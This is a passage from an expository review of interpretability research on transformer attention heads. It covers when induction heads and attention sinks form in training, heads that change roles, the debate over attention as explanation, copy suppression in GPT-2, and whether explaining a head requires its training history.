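Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked attention heads across up to ten training checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Xu reports that both OLMo models were trained on the same corpus, DCLM, while Pythia was trained on the Pile. The test texts contain a random pair of tokens A B among filler and end with a second A. Xu measured each head's attention from that last token to the relevant position and divided it by a baseline for other positions. A head counted as an induction head if this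 ratio reached 50, and as a sink if it reached 30.

The table gives the number of training tokens, in billions, at the first checkpoint to reach each milestone.

| Model | At least three induction heads | Sinks in 10% of heads | Sinks in 50% of heads | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 | 6 | 300 | 300 |
| OLMo 1B | 23 | 264 | 264 | 3,048 |
| OLMoE | 20 | 41 | 419 | 5,117 |

Induction heads appeared within about the first 2% of training in every model. Sinks took about 11 times as many tokens as the first induction heads to reach half of all heads in OLMo, and 21 times as many in OLMoE. In Pythia, sinks were still 46% of all heads at 80 billion tokens, so they passed half after somewhere between 13 and 48 times as many tokens as the first induction heads took.

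Xu concludes that induction heads and sinks form in separate events. The comparison is uneven, though, because the induction milestone needs only three heads and the sink milestone needs 64 or 128. OLMoE's first available checkpoint already had sinks in 3.5% of its heads, or about nine, which is more than its number of induction heads. In Pythia, too, sinks and induction heads appear at the same checkpoint. Only OLMo shows a clear gap at the start, with no sinks at 23 or 52 billion tokens, although Xu elsewhere dates its first sink to 10 billion. The data do clearly show that sinks keep spreading long after induction heads have formed.

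The ratios also let a head count as a sink with only about 11% of its weight on the first token when there are 256 tokens, whereas Gu and colleagues required 30%. With a stricter threshold, the sinks would appear even later. The test also uses random tokens, so a head like the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B would look like a sink. Part of the spread may therefore come from heads specialising in things that random text doesn't contain.

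The order of previous-token and induction heads is harder to establish. Xu set the milestone for previous-token heads at 30 heads, which OLMo reached at 117 billion tokens, long after its first induction heads formed. Since an induction head normally depends on a previous-token head, at least one previous-token head must have formed much earlier. Pythia reached both milestones at its 6-billion-token checkpoint. The previous checkpoint is at 1 billion, so their order is unclear.

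### Heads that change jobs

The heads that first perform a job are often not the ones that perform it at the end of training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, saw this in Pythia-160m on the sentences about Mary and John. Head 4.6 began copying the right name after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, but the model's performance stayed steady. The model's method for the task also stayed the same. At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step depended on the kinds of head that normally feed it, and the results changed little once the circuit had formed.

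He and colleagues found even more movement in one of their Pythia-160m runs. From step 20,000 to the end of training, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%, but the share of prompts on which the best single head could switch the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

Xu's results for induction heads are similar. The heads that passed the test when the first ones formed and the heads that passed at the end overlapped by only 29–33%. These percentages come from very few heads: two out of six in Pythia, one out of three in OLMo and two out of seven in OLMoE. OLMo kept its one early induction head and gained two more. OLMoE, however, lost its two strongest early induction heads, whose ratios fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1.

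Xu then ablated the heads that had lost the pattern. In Pythia, three of them had become sinks. Removing all three lowered accuracy on the test by 10.2 percentage points when they first formed, but made almost no difference at the end of training. Removing an OLMoE head that had become a sink also had no detectable effect. Another OLMoE head, 6.1, had become a duplicate-token head, and removing it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, clearly more than removing random heads from the same layer.

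Xu explains this by saying that finding the earlier copy is a step in induction, so head 6.1 had changed roles within the circuit. This is possible, but the usual induction circuit, made up of a previous-token head and an induction head, has no such step. The ablation shows that head 6.1 matters, but not how it contributes.

The finished models also nearly always fail the test used in the ablations. Their accuracy was only about 4–5% at the last checkpoint, but it must have been above 10% earlier, when removing a few heads could lower it by 10 points. Some of the apparent turnover may therefore be a decline in this particular skill. Small differences are also hard to interpret at such low accuracy. In an earlier test by Xu on Pythia 1B, removing one random set of heads gave a result of 36%, while eight other random sets averaged 8%. The later study therefore compares each ablation with several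 random sets. It measures performance only on random tokens, so a head that became a sink may still be useful on ordinary text.

In all three models, once a head passed the threshold for a sink, it stayed above that threshold at every later checkpoint.

### Are the first two layers off limits for sinks?

Xu found no sinks in layers 0 and 1 of any model at any checkpoint, and calls this "an architectural property, not a learned outcome". The evidence doesn't support such a strong claim. Pythia never developed sinks in layers 2 and 3 either, but OLMo did, so if a model never forms sinks in a layer during training, the architecture isn't necessarily the reason. OLMoE had no sink in layer 2 until 2.5 trillion tokens, about halfway through its training. If training had stopped before then, layer 2 would also have seemed unable to form sinks.

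A counterexample is the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, which is in the first layer and attends to the start token by default.

The difference may come from how the texts begin. With rotary encoding, nothing in the first layer's input marks a token as the first one, so a head there can't easily recognise an ordinary word in that position, but it can recognise a special start token by its content. Gemma's texts begin with such a token, while Xu mentions only filler and random tokens in the test texts. This would explain the absence of sinks in layer 0, but it is less convincing for layer 1, because heads in layer 0 could already have marked the first position. Running the same test with and without a start token would help check this explanation.

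### What is predictable

A weak form of universality fits this evidence best. From the architecture, the data and the optimiser settings, one can predict that an ordinary language model will develop previous-token and induction heads, roughly when they will appear in training, and to some extent how deep in the network they will be. These features recur because the training text in every run contains the same repeated phrases and split words, and because the same limits apply to what one layer can compute.

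Chance largely determines which heads come to perform a function, how many share it and which still perform it at the end of training. The similar accuracy of the ten Pythia-160m runs suggests that the loss differs little between arrangements. Training settings affect how much heads vary by chance, since weight decay made heads more alike across runs without improving the models' predictions.

Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 500 million parameters. Larger models may be steadier, since Tigges and colleagues found that circuit membership fluctuated less during training in the larger Pythia models. The timing of sinks is the least certain finding because Xu had only one run of each model. The sudden spread of sinks in OLMo, from 7% to 70% of heads between two checkpoints, could be typical of that architecture and corpus or peculiar to that run.

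## What an attention pattern shows about a trained model

Whichever head ends up with a pattern, someone reading the finished model sees where the head attends and has to infer what it does. The inference usually runs like this:

1. The head attends to token X.
2. So it moves information from X.
3. So the model uses that information in its prediction.
4. So this is what the head does on every input.

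The pattern itself establishes only the opening observation. Each "so" can fail, and each needs its own evidence.

### Attending to a token and moving information from it

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the length of what each token adds to a head's output:

contribution(i, j) = length of [weight(i, j) · xⱼW_V W_O]

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. The markers that separate paragraphs received large weights but contributed little, as expected of attention sinks. The correlation between a token's weight and the length of its value was −0.69 for these markers, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for other tokens. The lengths typically varied by about 22% around a head's average, so raw weights are most misleading where sinks are involved and much less so elsewhere.

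Length is still a crude measure. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel, and a long vector has no effect if later layers do not use its direction.

Another problem is that the residual stream at a position contains more than the token there. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined individual heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a". This pattern looks meaningless unless one knows that an earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and left information about Zambia at "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight on "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. With the 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27, so the head reacts to a country that doesn't fit the text, but less strongly than the original example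 suggests.

Heads with different attention patterns can also move the same information. In one small model with two layers of attention heads, some first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. All copies of a token, such as "Democratic", have the same value at that stage, so the head's output is the same as if it had attended only to the current token.

Sometimes the useful information is whether a head attends at all. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two fit together, and another group does so if they don't. Both groups read fairly generic information from "banana". The researchers weakened "yellow" and strengthened "red" in the heads' queries, which shifted attention from the first group to the second and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Describing these heads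 as fetching facts about bananas would miss how they affect the answer.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Even if a head moves information from a token, the prediction may not depend on it. Researchers argued about this in 2019, mostly using recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry a running summary. In these models, a single attention layer combined the summaries into a prediction.

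Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They found that neither held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between the weights and a gradient-based measure of importance was 0.37. It was 0.65 in a simpler model that processed each word separately, which suggests that mixing between words before the attention layer caused part of the disagreement.

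They then searched for different attention weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste". Weights that emphasised "was" instead gave the same score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. It is hard to argue that the model called the review negative because it attended to "waste" if attending to "was" would have given the same score. There were exceptions. When a model correctly identified diabetes from a few telling words in a patient's notes, changing the weights usually did change the prediction.

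Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false, and found that some of the tasks barely needed attention. On one set of news articles, making all the weights equal lowered the F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960.

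Wiegreffe and Pinter met their own objection by training whole models to imitate the original predictions while attending differently. This worked, although the attention patterns differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. They then tested whether each set of attention weights picked out useful words by giving it to a simple model that processed words one at a time.

| Weights given to the simple model | F1 on diabetes | F1 on film reviews |
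|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| From the original attention model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| From the imitating model | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most useful here, so training had put information about the task into them. On a fourth task, diagnosing types of anaemia, the imitating model's weights were just as useful.

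Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether an explanation has to be *plausible*, meaning that it makes sense to a person, or *faithful*, meaning that it describes what the model relied on. This is a good reply to the claim that attention weights are arbitrary. It doesn't justify inferring what a model uses from its attention pattern, because that inference requires faithfulness, and their own imitating models made similar predictions with quite different attention.

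The question is harder to settle for transformers because they have hundreds of heads rather than a single set of attention weights. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) addresses it by intervening on attention in language models such as GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. It first confirms that the intervention moved 16–24% of the attention, then checks whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction.

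A more constructive result comes from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. They wanted to predict how much a model's answer would change if one removed part of the prompt. Averaging attention over all heads is unreliable for this, and did quite badly on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. They instead gave each head a learned coefficient:

influence of a token = Σ over heads h of [coefficient of h × weight that h gives the token]

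Researchers set the coefficients by removing random parts of 2,000 prompts, 32 times each, and measuring the effects. On new prompts, the resulting formula matched methods that need dozens of fresh removals per prompt.

Attention weights therefore contain information about what a model uses, but finding out which heads' weights to trust requires interventions. The coefficients also give little information about what any head does, because if two heads always attended to the same tokens, the method could rely on either of them.

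### What ablation adds

The 2026 review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* cites early ablation studies in which the heads with the highest average weights were not always the most important. It gives heads that attend to neighbouring words as an example of high weight and low importance. This doesn't hold for all such heads, since removing the previous-word head lowered the scores of Raganato and colleagues' translation models by about 3 BLEU points.

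An ablation result applies only to the inputs tested. The effect can even reverse on other inputs, because a head that lowers accuracy on one task may improve predictions on ordinary text. Testing on a wide range of inputs often shows that a head does several things.

### Heads with several jobs

One well-documented case is head 1.4 in a small four-layer model with attention heads but no feed-forward layers. Researchers ran the model on 5,000 prompts of web text and code from its training distribution and collected about 5 million rows of the head's attention pattern, one for each current position. They assigned a row to a behaviour only if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the row.

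Rows most often attended to the last few tokens, and next most often to the tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Some combined attention to recent tokens with induction. Many fitted none of the categories, including about 87% of the rows for certain line breaks followed by spaces. A good share of those seemed to attend to an earlier line break with deeper indentation, which helps predict the layout of code.

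The researchers then wrote prompts for three of these behaviours. At the position where the behaviour occurred, they forced the head to attend only to the start token.

| Behaviour of head 1.4 | Right token ranked first | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending to deeper indentation | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attending to recent tokens | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

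Doing the same at other positions made little difference. The model therefore relies on all three behaviours. Someone who had tested the head only on repeated text would have called it an induction head and missed the other two. The prompts were built to bring out each behaviour, so these figures don't measure how much each one matters in ordinary text.

Larger models contain such heads too. Luger and colleagues describe an early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from one line break to the previous one. Researchers first studied it because this helps to measure line width. On a broad sample of text, the head also attends from the second part of a split word to the first (from "ability" to "interpret") and from the end of a year to its beginning (from "776" to "1"). The queries, keys and outputs for the three behaviours form separate clusters, which suggests that the behaviours are distinct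 inside the head as well. Averaging the attention pattern by distance would merge two of them, because word pieces and years both involve attention to the previous token.

The opposite mistake is to treat one behaviour as several. The same researchers revisited a head they had seen attend to the correct answer in multiple-choice questions. None of its strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. In dialogues and other settings, it seemed to attend to and copy whatever the model was about to mention again. The researchers think this is one general behaviour, but can't yet describe it precisely enough to test.

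*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports that, in translation, some heads in models such as EuroLLM and Gemma 3 helped with several relations between words, across different languages and grammatical problems. The paper suggests that these heads' outputs may share a component that is useful in all these cases.

### Induction heads that use more than one match

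Even when a head performs induction, the standard account of the circuit may describe it poorly. In that account, the query comes from the current token, the key from the output of a previous-token head, and the value from the token to be copied. Researchers tested this account with causal scrubbing in a model with two layers of eight attention heads. Causal scrubbing replaces every activation that a hypothesis implies is irrelevant with the corresponding activation from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should stay the same.

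For predictions after tokens where induction tends to help, the normal loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received an unrelated text. The table gives the share of this increase that was avoided when the heads received only the information they need under the standard account.

| What the induction heads still received correctly | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Values from the token vectors only | 90% |
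| Keys from the previous-token head's record only | 79% |
| Queries from the current token's vector only | 51% |
| All three restrictions together | 35% |

The account works fairly well for what the heads copy but much less well for how they choose where to attend. The combined figure rose to 62% when the researchers allowed for the average behaviour of all the first-layer heads, and to 76% when they let queries and keys draw on the last three tokens instead of one token each. It reached 86% when they also included the first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token.

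The standard account may be slightly better than the 35% suggests, since activity from an unrelated text can mislead a head as well as deprive it of information. But the improvement from using three tokens makes sense, because if "the" has occurred twenty times, the words before it help to identify which occurrence is relevant.

In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, an Alibaba language model, a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* repeated seven times and looked at induction heads in one layer. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third to all of them about equally. When they scrambled the words of the third repetition, two heads almost stopped attending to it.

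Saanum and Schulz then made three versions of the phrase with the same words in different orders and repeated each version three times, in mixed order. A head that matched only the current token would attend equally to all the versions. Most of the heads attended more to the version being repeated at that point. One head did so only after the third phrase, which the researchers interpret as a sign of learning within the prompt, perhaps driven by prediction errors.

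A simpler explanation is that the heads match several preceding tokens, as in the causal-scrubbing experiment. Early in the sequence, the heads have few earlier copies of the right version to attend to, so a fixed rule could also appear to improve. Either way, the heads' keys must contain more than a record of one previous token.

### Explaining a score

Kamath and colleagues developed a more direct way to find out why a head attends where it does. They first break down the residual stream into features, which are directions that tend to correspond to something a person can name, such as "first name" or "correct answer". They find these with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild the residual stream from a small number of active features. If the features at position i are f₁, f₂, … and those at position j are g₁, g₂, …, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

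score(i, j) = Σₐ Σ_b (fₐW_Q) · (g_bW_K) / √d

The attention score is a sum of terms that each measure how much one feature of the query and one feature of the key together add to the score, plus terms for biases and for whatever the features fail to capture.

In one prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku reads about "Aunt Mary Sue" and later has to complete "Aunt Mary". Part of the relevant heads' attention scores comes from a "Mary" feature in the query and a "token after Mary" feature in the key, which is ordinary induction. Another part comes from features for the names of aunts and uncles at both positions. Pairs that mix these two kinds of features add little.

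Suppose the ordinary match adds 3.0 to the score, the match on aunts and uncles adds 2.0, and the two mixed pairs add 0.3 in total. If 99 other tokens score 0, the total of 5.3 gives "Sue" about 67% of the weight. If removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key lowers the score by 2.1, the weight falls to about 20%. The attention pattern would look like induction in either case, but induction alone would be too weak to produce most of the original 67%.

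Interventions support this account. When an earlier sentence contains "Aunt Sally", the model normally completes "Aunt" with "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of selected heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to change 3–10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensated. When they froze the other heads' patterns, they needed fewer than half as many changes.

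The method depends on how well the features reconstruct the residual stream, and each explanation applies to only one prompt. Kamath and colleagues name heads after their role in that prompt, and don't expect the same heads to have only that role on other prompts.

### One head through the checks

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is one of the two late heads that attend to a name in the sentences about Mary and John and make that name less likely. Its attention pattern looks like a name-copying head's. On repeated random tokens, it lowers the probability of the correct next token more than any other head in the model, so it appears to work against the right answer in both tests.

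*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives a better description of head 10.7. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the token's probability. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to "love" and suppresses it, which leaves more probability for "war".

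Researchers checked what one attention head writes by calculating how attending to each token in the vocabulary changes the scores for the next token. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was itself among the ten whose scores fell most. The calculation assumes that a position holds information about only one token, but the result was similar in natural text, where the attended token was among the ten most suppressed in 78% of the cases with high attention.

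The query-key product explains where head 10.7 attends. McDougall and colleagues used a query representing a predicted token and compared the scores of keys for every token in the vocabulary. The key for the same token scored highest 95.7% of the time. The match was much weaker when the query represented a token the model had just read. This distinguishes head 10.7 from a duplicate-token head, which attends to earlier copies of the token just read. On repeated random tokens, head 10.7 can attend to the same position as an induction head, but it does so because induction heads in earlier layers have already predicted the token at that position.

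Removing the head raised the loss on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data, so the head helps on average. The narrow tests had pointed to a different conclusion. The researchers sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head mattered most, which account for about half of its benefit. In 80% of the sampled predictions, the head was suppressing a copy.

To measure how much of the head this description covers, they removed everything except copy suppression. They kept only the part of the output that lowers the attended token, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They then compared the change in the model's predictions with the change from removing the head's direct effect entirely:

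effect explained = 1 − (change when only copy suppression remains) / (change when nothing remains)

This came to 76.9%. Restricting only what the head writes left 81.1% of the effect, and restricting only where it attends left 95.2%, so most of the loss comes from restricting what the head writes.

Copy suppression also makes ablations of other heads harder to interpret. Suppose a head raises the score of "Mary" by 3, and head 10.7 lowers it by 1 in response. Removing the copying head also removes the suppression, so the score falls by only 2. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three main heads that copy the name in the sentences about Mary and John, head 10.7 and a similar head accounted for 39% of the compensation. Ablation alone would therefore underestimate the effect of those three heads.

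The account doesn't predict exactly how strongly the head suppresses a token in a given context, and it leaves about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained. McDougall and colleagues found signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 Medium and in Pythia models, but did not work out the mechanism in those models.

### What a label can claim

Few heads have had this much scrutiny, and most labels rest on a single score. Definitions also differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) labels heads "induction" by their attention weight on the earlier copy of the current token, a pattern usually attributed to duplicate-token heads. Using the token after the copy instead gives 86.9% of heads the same label, but the heads whose labels changed outnumber the 100 of 1,088 that showed the usual induction pattern.

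A label for an attention head is useful if it supports predictions about the head, even if it leaves out much of what the head does. For example, the prefix-matching score picks out heads whose appearance in training researchers can predict, and which largely disappear when the loss stops rewarding repeats. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) objects to sorting heads into separate named classes, arguing that this hides how they are related and ignores that one head can have several roles, but these objections don't justify dropping the labels.

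High prefix-matching and copying scores justify calling a head an induction head on repeated random tokens. They don't imply that the head finds its match using a single previous token, that it does nothing else, or that the model would do worse without it. A head that loses the label can still matter, as did the OLMoE head that became a duplicate-token head.

A low score is equally limited as evidence against induction. Luger and colleagues found a head that matches rhymes in verse. It attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", then copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would. This doesn't raise the score because no token repeats.

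Even an accurate label can leave out the limits of a head's behaviour. One head links the two parts of a year. Its attention patterns and the features behind its scores suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tested each year, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

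## Whether explaining a head requires its training history

McDougall and colleagues worked out what head 10.7 does by studying the finished GPT-2 small, without knowing how training had produced the head. Naomi Saphra, a computer scientist who studies how language models develop during training, thinks looking only at finished models can mislead researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models. She calls the habit "interpretability creationism".

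### The argument from leftovers and side effects

In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in the online magazine The Gradient, Saphra argues roughly as follows:

1. Gradient descent built every structure in a trained model, step by step.
2. Some of these structures are leftovers that once had a use, and others are side effects that never had one.
3. In a finished model, leftovers and side effects can look just like working parts.
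4. Researchers should therefore study training as well as the finished model.

A side effect is what earlier sections called a by-product. A leftover, which Saphra compares to the human tailbone, may instead have begun as a fitted pattern and later stopped being useful.

A later essay by Saphra, *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, describes a plausible explanation that turned out to be wrong. The tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird, lays eggs with markings unique to each female. European naturalists assumed the markings were camouflage, but Charles Swynnerton suggested that they help a prinia tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. Some of the evidence for his explanation is historical. Nesting birds have more elaborate egg markings on continents where such parasites have existed longer. When a host species spreads to an island without parasites,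 its eggs lose their markings over generations.

The parable is a good warning against guessing a function from appearance, but less convincing as an argument that explanation requires history. Camouflage never explained why each bird's eggs were different. A biologist could also test what the markings do now by putting a foreign egg in the nest and seeing whether the bird throws it out.

Ablation is the equivalent test for a head, and Saphra thinks it can go wrong in two ways. First, it can make a leftover head look important if the rest of the model has adapted to it. For example, if the head adds 2 to a token's score and a later layer subtracts 2, they cancel out, but removing the head alone lowers the score by 2. Second, ablation can make a structure look unimportant even though the model needed it earlier in training to reach its final state. Saphra compares this to webbing that lets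 an animal glide before its descendants develop wings.

In a 2025 interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she gives an example from networks that classify images. Some of their neurons respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, although their selectivity might suggest that the network needs them.

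*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity rises during the first few passes through the data and then falls. Ablating selective neurons in the early and middle layers does much more harm in that first phase than later. The paper concludes that these neurons are left over from a stage when they helped the network learn. But ablation at an early checkpoint shows only that the network depended on the neurons then. Networks that never formed them improved, which suggests that the network might have learned just as well without them. Ablation late in training also shows that the neurons matter less than they appear to, so their history mainly explains why they are there.

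### What tests on a finished model can settle

The best reply to Saphra is that what a head does now is a separate question from why it is there. The biologist Niko Tinbergen made a similar distinction in 1963, when he separated four questions about an animal's behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, what it is for and how it evolved. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies these questions to AI and notes that mechanism is already the usual focus of research on model internals. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) builds this focus into its definition of the field, which covers explanations of the network in isolation.

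Saphra accepts much of this. In her essay in The Gradient, she says that causal claims require interventions and that some claims need no history, since even ancient people could tell that eyes see. She concludes that studying training should supplement other methods. She went further in Quanta Magazine, saying that people who don't understand a model's origins don't understand why anything in it works. That is true if "why" means where a structure came from, but not if it means how the structure produces the model's output.

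*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that interventions on a finished model can show that a component matters without showing what its role is. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but after permanent damage to the region the birds recover their song. The sudden silencing apparently disturbs other regions that the song does depend on. The paper proposes designing interventions for which competing accounts predict different results, which would improve tests on finished models without requiring their training history.

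*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), which Saphra co-wrote, presents a harder case for the reply. The researchers trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or by counting. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy. The researchers then tested them on strings such as ")(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not properly nested.

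Some one-layer models followed neither rule on these unfamiliar strings and instead accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. Other one-layer models had gone through a similar stage earlier in training. Li and colleagues suspect that this rule was a leftover that the models had learned to override only on familiar strings. The rule survived only in models trained without weight decay, which would tend to erase it.

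Ordinary ablation could easily miss such a structure. Replacing every attention pattern with uniform attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it had large effects on unfamiliar strings, some of them positive. Models with heads that tracked where the nesting broke down usually followed the nesting rule. However, one type of these heads worked against the rule, and models with that type did better on unfamiliar strings once their attention was uniform. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are either side effects of learning the rule or useful heads that malfunction on unfamiliar input.

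Even in this case, tests on finished models revealed the odd behaviour once the researchers chose unusual enough strings. The training checkpoints then suggested where it had come from. Knowing a head's training history can help researchers decide what to look for when they can't test every possible input.

### Suppressing a pattern during training

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues changed an attention pattern during training to see whether it mattered. They studied BERT, which learns by predicting hidden words. Some of its heads attend from a word to a grammatically related word, such as from a verb to its object. Earlier researchers had found these heads in trained models and shown that removing them did more damage than removing other heads.

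The experiment added a term to the loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ Σ γ(i, j)

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalises attention to grammatical partners, and a negative λ rewards it. The researchers trained each setting with three random seeds.

In ordinary training, the model's attention to grammatical partners rose abruptly after about 20,000 steps. Immediately afterwards, the model improved on BLiMP, a test of whether it prefers a grammatical sentence to a similar ungrammatical one. Rewarding the attention pattern made both changes happen earlier, and penalising it throughout training prevented both. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps.

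| Attention to grammatical partners | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model needs this pattern to handle complex grammar. Comparing finished models had not revealed this, since the strength of the pattern and grammatical ability were uncorrelated across 25 BERT models with different seeds. But the penalised models still learned a fair amount of grammar, since they scored above the 50% that guessing would get on BLiMP. The penalty also makes it harder for any head to move information between linked words, so some of the damage may come from this restriction rather than from the lack of specialised heads.

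The benefit of a brief penalty suggests that the pattern competes with another useful strategy early in training. But the benefit is small. The researchers chose 3,000 steps because that setting gave the lowest loss, and the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. No test on a finished model could have shown the more striking result, that the abrupt rise in attention to grammatical partners never came when the penalty lasted too long, even after the researchers removed it.

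The training experiment agreed with the earlier ablations on whether the grammatical heads are functional. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, found a case where training experiments and ablations gave different answers. They measured how well a model's word probabilities predict the time people take to read each word. The fit improves early in training, peaks around when induction heads and grammatical heads form, and then levels off or gets worse.

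Ablating those heads one at a time did not consistently improve the fit, as it should have if the heads themselves were making it worse. Discouraging them from forming during training did reduce the decline. Aoyama and Wilcox conclude that forming these heads changes what the model learns afterwards. If so, an event in training partly explains the model's later behaviour, and removing the heads afterwards cannot undo it. This is probably the best case for Saphra's view, though single-head ablations can miss an effect that several heads share, and a training penalty can change more than the heads it targets.

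### Tracing a head to its training data

A head's history also includes the texts that shaped it. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, first find the period of training in which a head forms. They then choose a quantity f that measures how well the head does its job. For an induction head, f is the amount that the head's output directly adds to the score of the correct next token in repeated random sequences. The influence of a training text z is

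influence(z) = −∇L(z) · H⁻¹∇f

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on that text, ∇f is the gradient of f, and H is a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. All three are calculated with respect to the head's own parameters only. The formula estimates how much f would change if the text counted slightly more in training.

For example, suppose the head has a single parameter, and raising it lowers the loss on a text at a rate of 2 and raises f at a rate of 3. If the curvature H is 4, the influence is −(−2) × 3/4 = 1.5. The positive sign means the text strengthens the head. In a real head, H requires too much computation to find exactly, so the researchers approximate it.

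They applied the method to four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. For the smallest, they scored all 1,024,000 texts from 1,000 training steps and selected the top 100,000. Many of the highest-scoring texts were repetitive, including XML files, LaTeX, computer code and meaningless strings that repeated the same few characters.

The researchers then retrained the models. Leaving the selected texts out of the updates made the induction heads form later or more weakly, and adding extra copies made them form sooner. Removing or adding the same number of random texts had little effect. Previous-token heads responded the same way to the texts selected for them.

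Induction heads learn from repetition, so Chen, Luo and Pan tested whether the method was simply finding repetitive text. The selected texts had a larger effect than others matched for repeated two- and three-token sequences, subject area and variety. Repeating the scoring with different random seeds produced largely the same ranking. However, the retrained models kept Pythia's original seeds and data order, so the experiments don't show how much the effect would vary between independent training runs.

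The selected texts mainly affected how fast the heads formed, and the heads eventually reached similar scores with or without them. Influential texts were spread evenly through training, and the induction score still rose when the researchers ignored 95% of the texts in part of the period. Induction heads therefore come from repetition throughout the corpus, not from a particular set of XML files, although some texts contribute more than others.

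The method also explains the type of head better than the individual head. In the 14-million-parameter model, texts that strengthened one induction head strengthened the others too. Those texts help explain why the model has induction heads, but not why head 3.3 became one. In the largest model, the same kind of intervention weakened some heads and strengthened others, as though the function had moved from some heads to others. The score also leaves out indirect effects, such as a text that helps an induction head by improving the previous-token head it relies on.

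Chen, Luo and Pan also claim that removing or adding these texts provides direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. They use nearly the same measure of in-context learning as Olsson and colleagues. Şahin and colleagues found that this kind of measure mostly reflects copying. It jumped in their ordinary model, but the jump disappeared when they counted only tokens that copying could not predict. Chen, Luo and Pan's experiment therefore supports a link between induction heads and copying, but provides much less evidence about other ways of using context.

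### What a head is "for"

Nobody designed the induction heads in a language model, so the claim that a head is for copying can't be about a designer's intention. It could mean that the head currently improves the model's predictions by copying tokens, or that training produced the head because copying lowered the loss. A head that is for copying in the second, historical sense has a fitted pattern.

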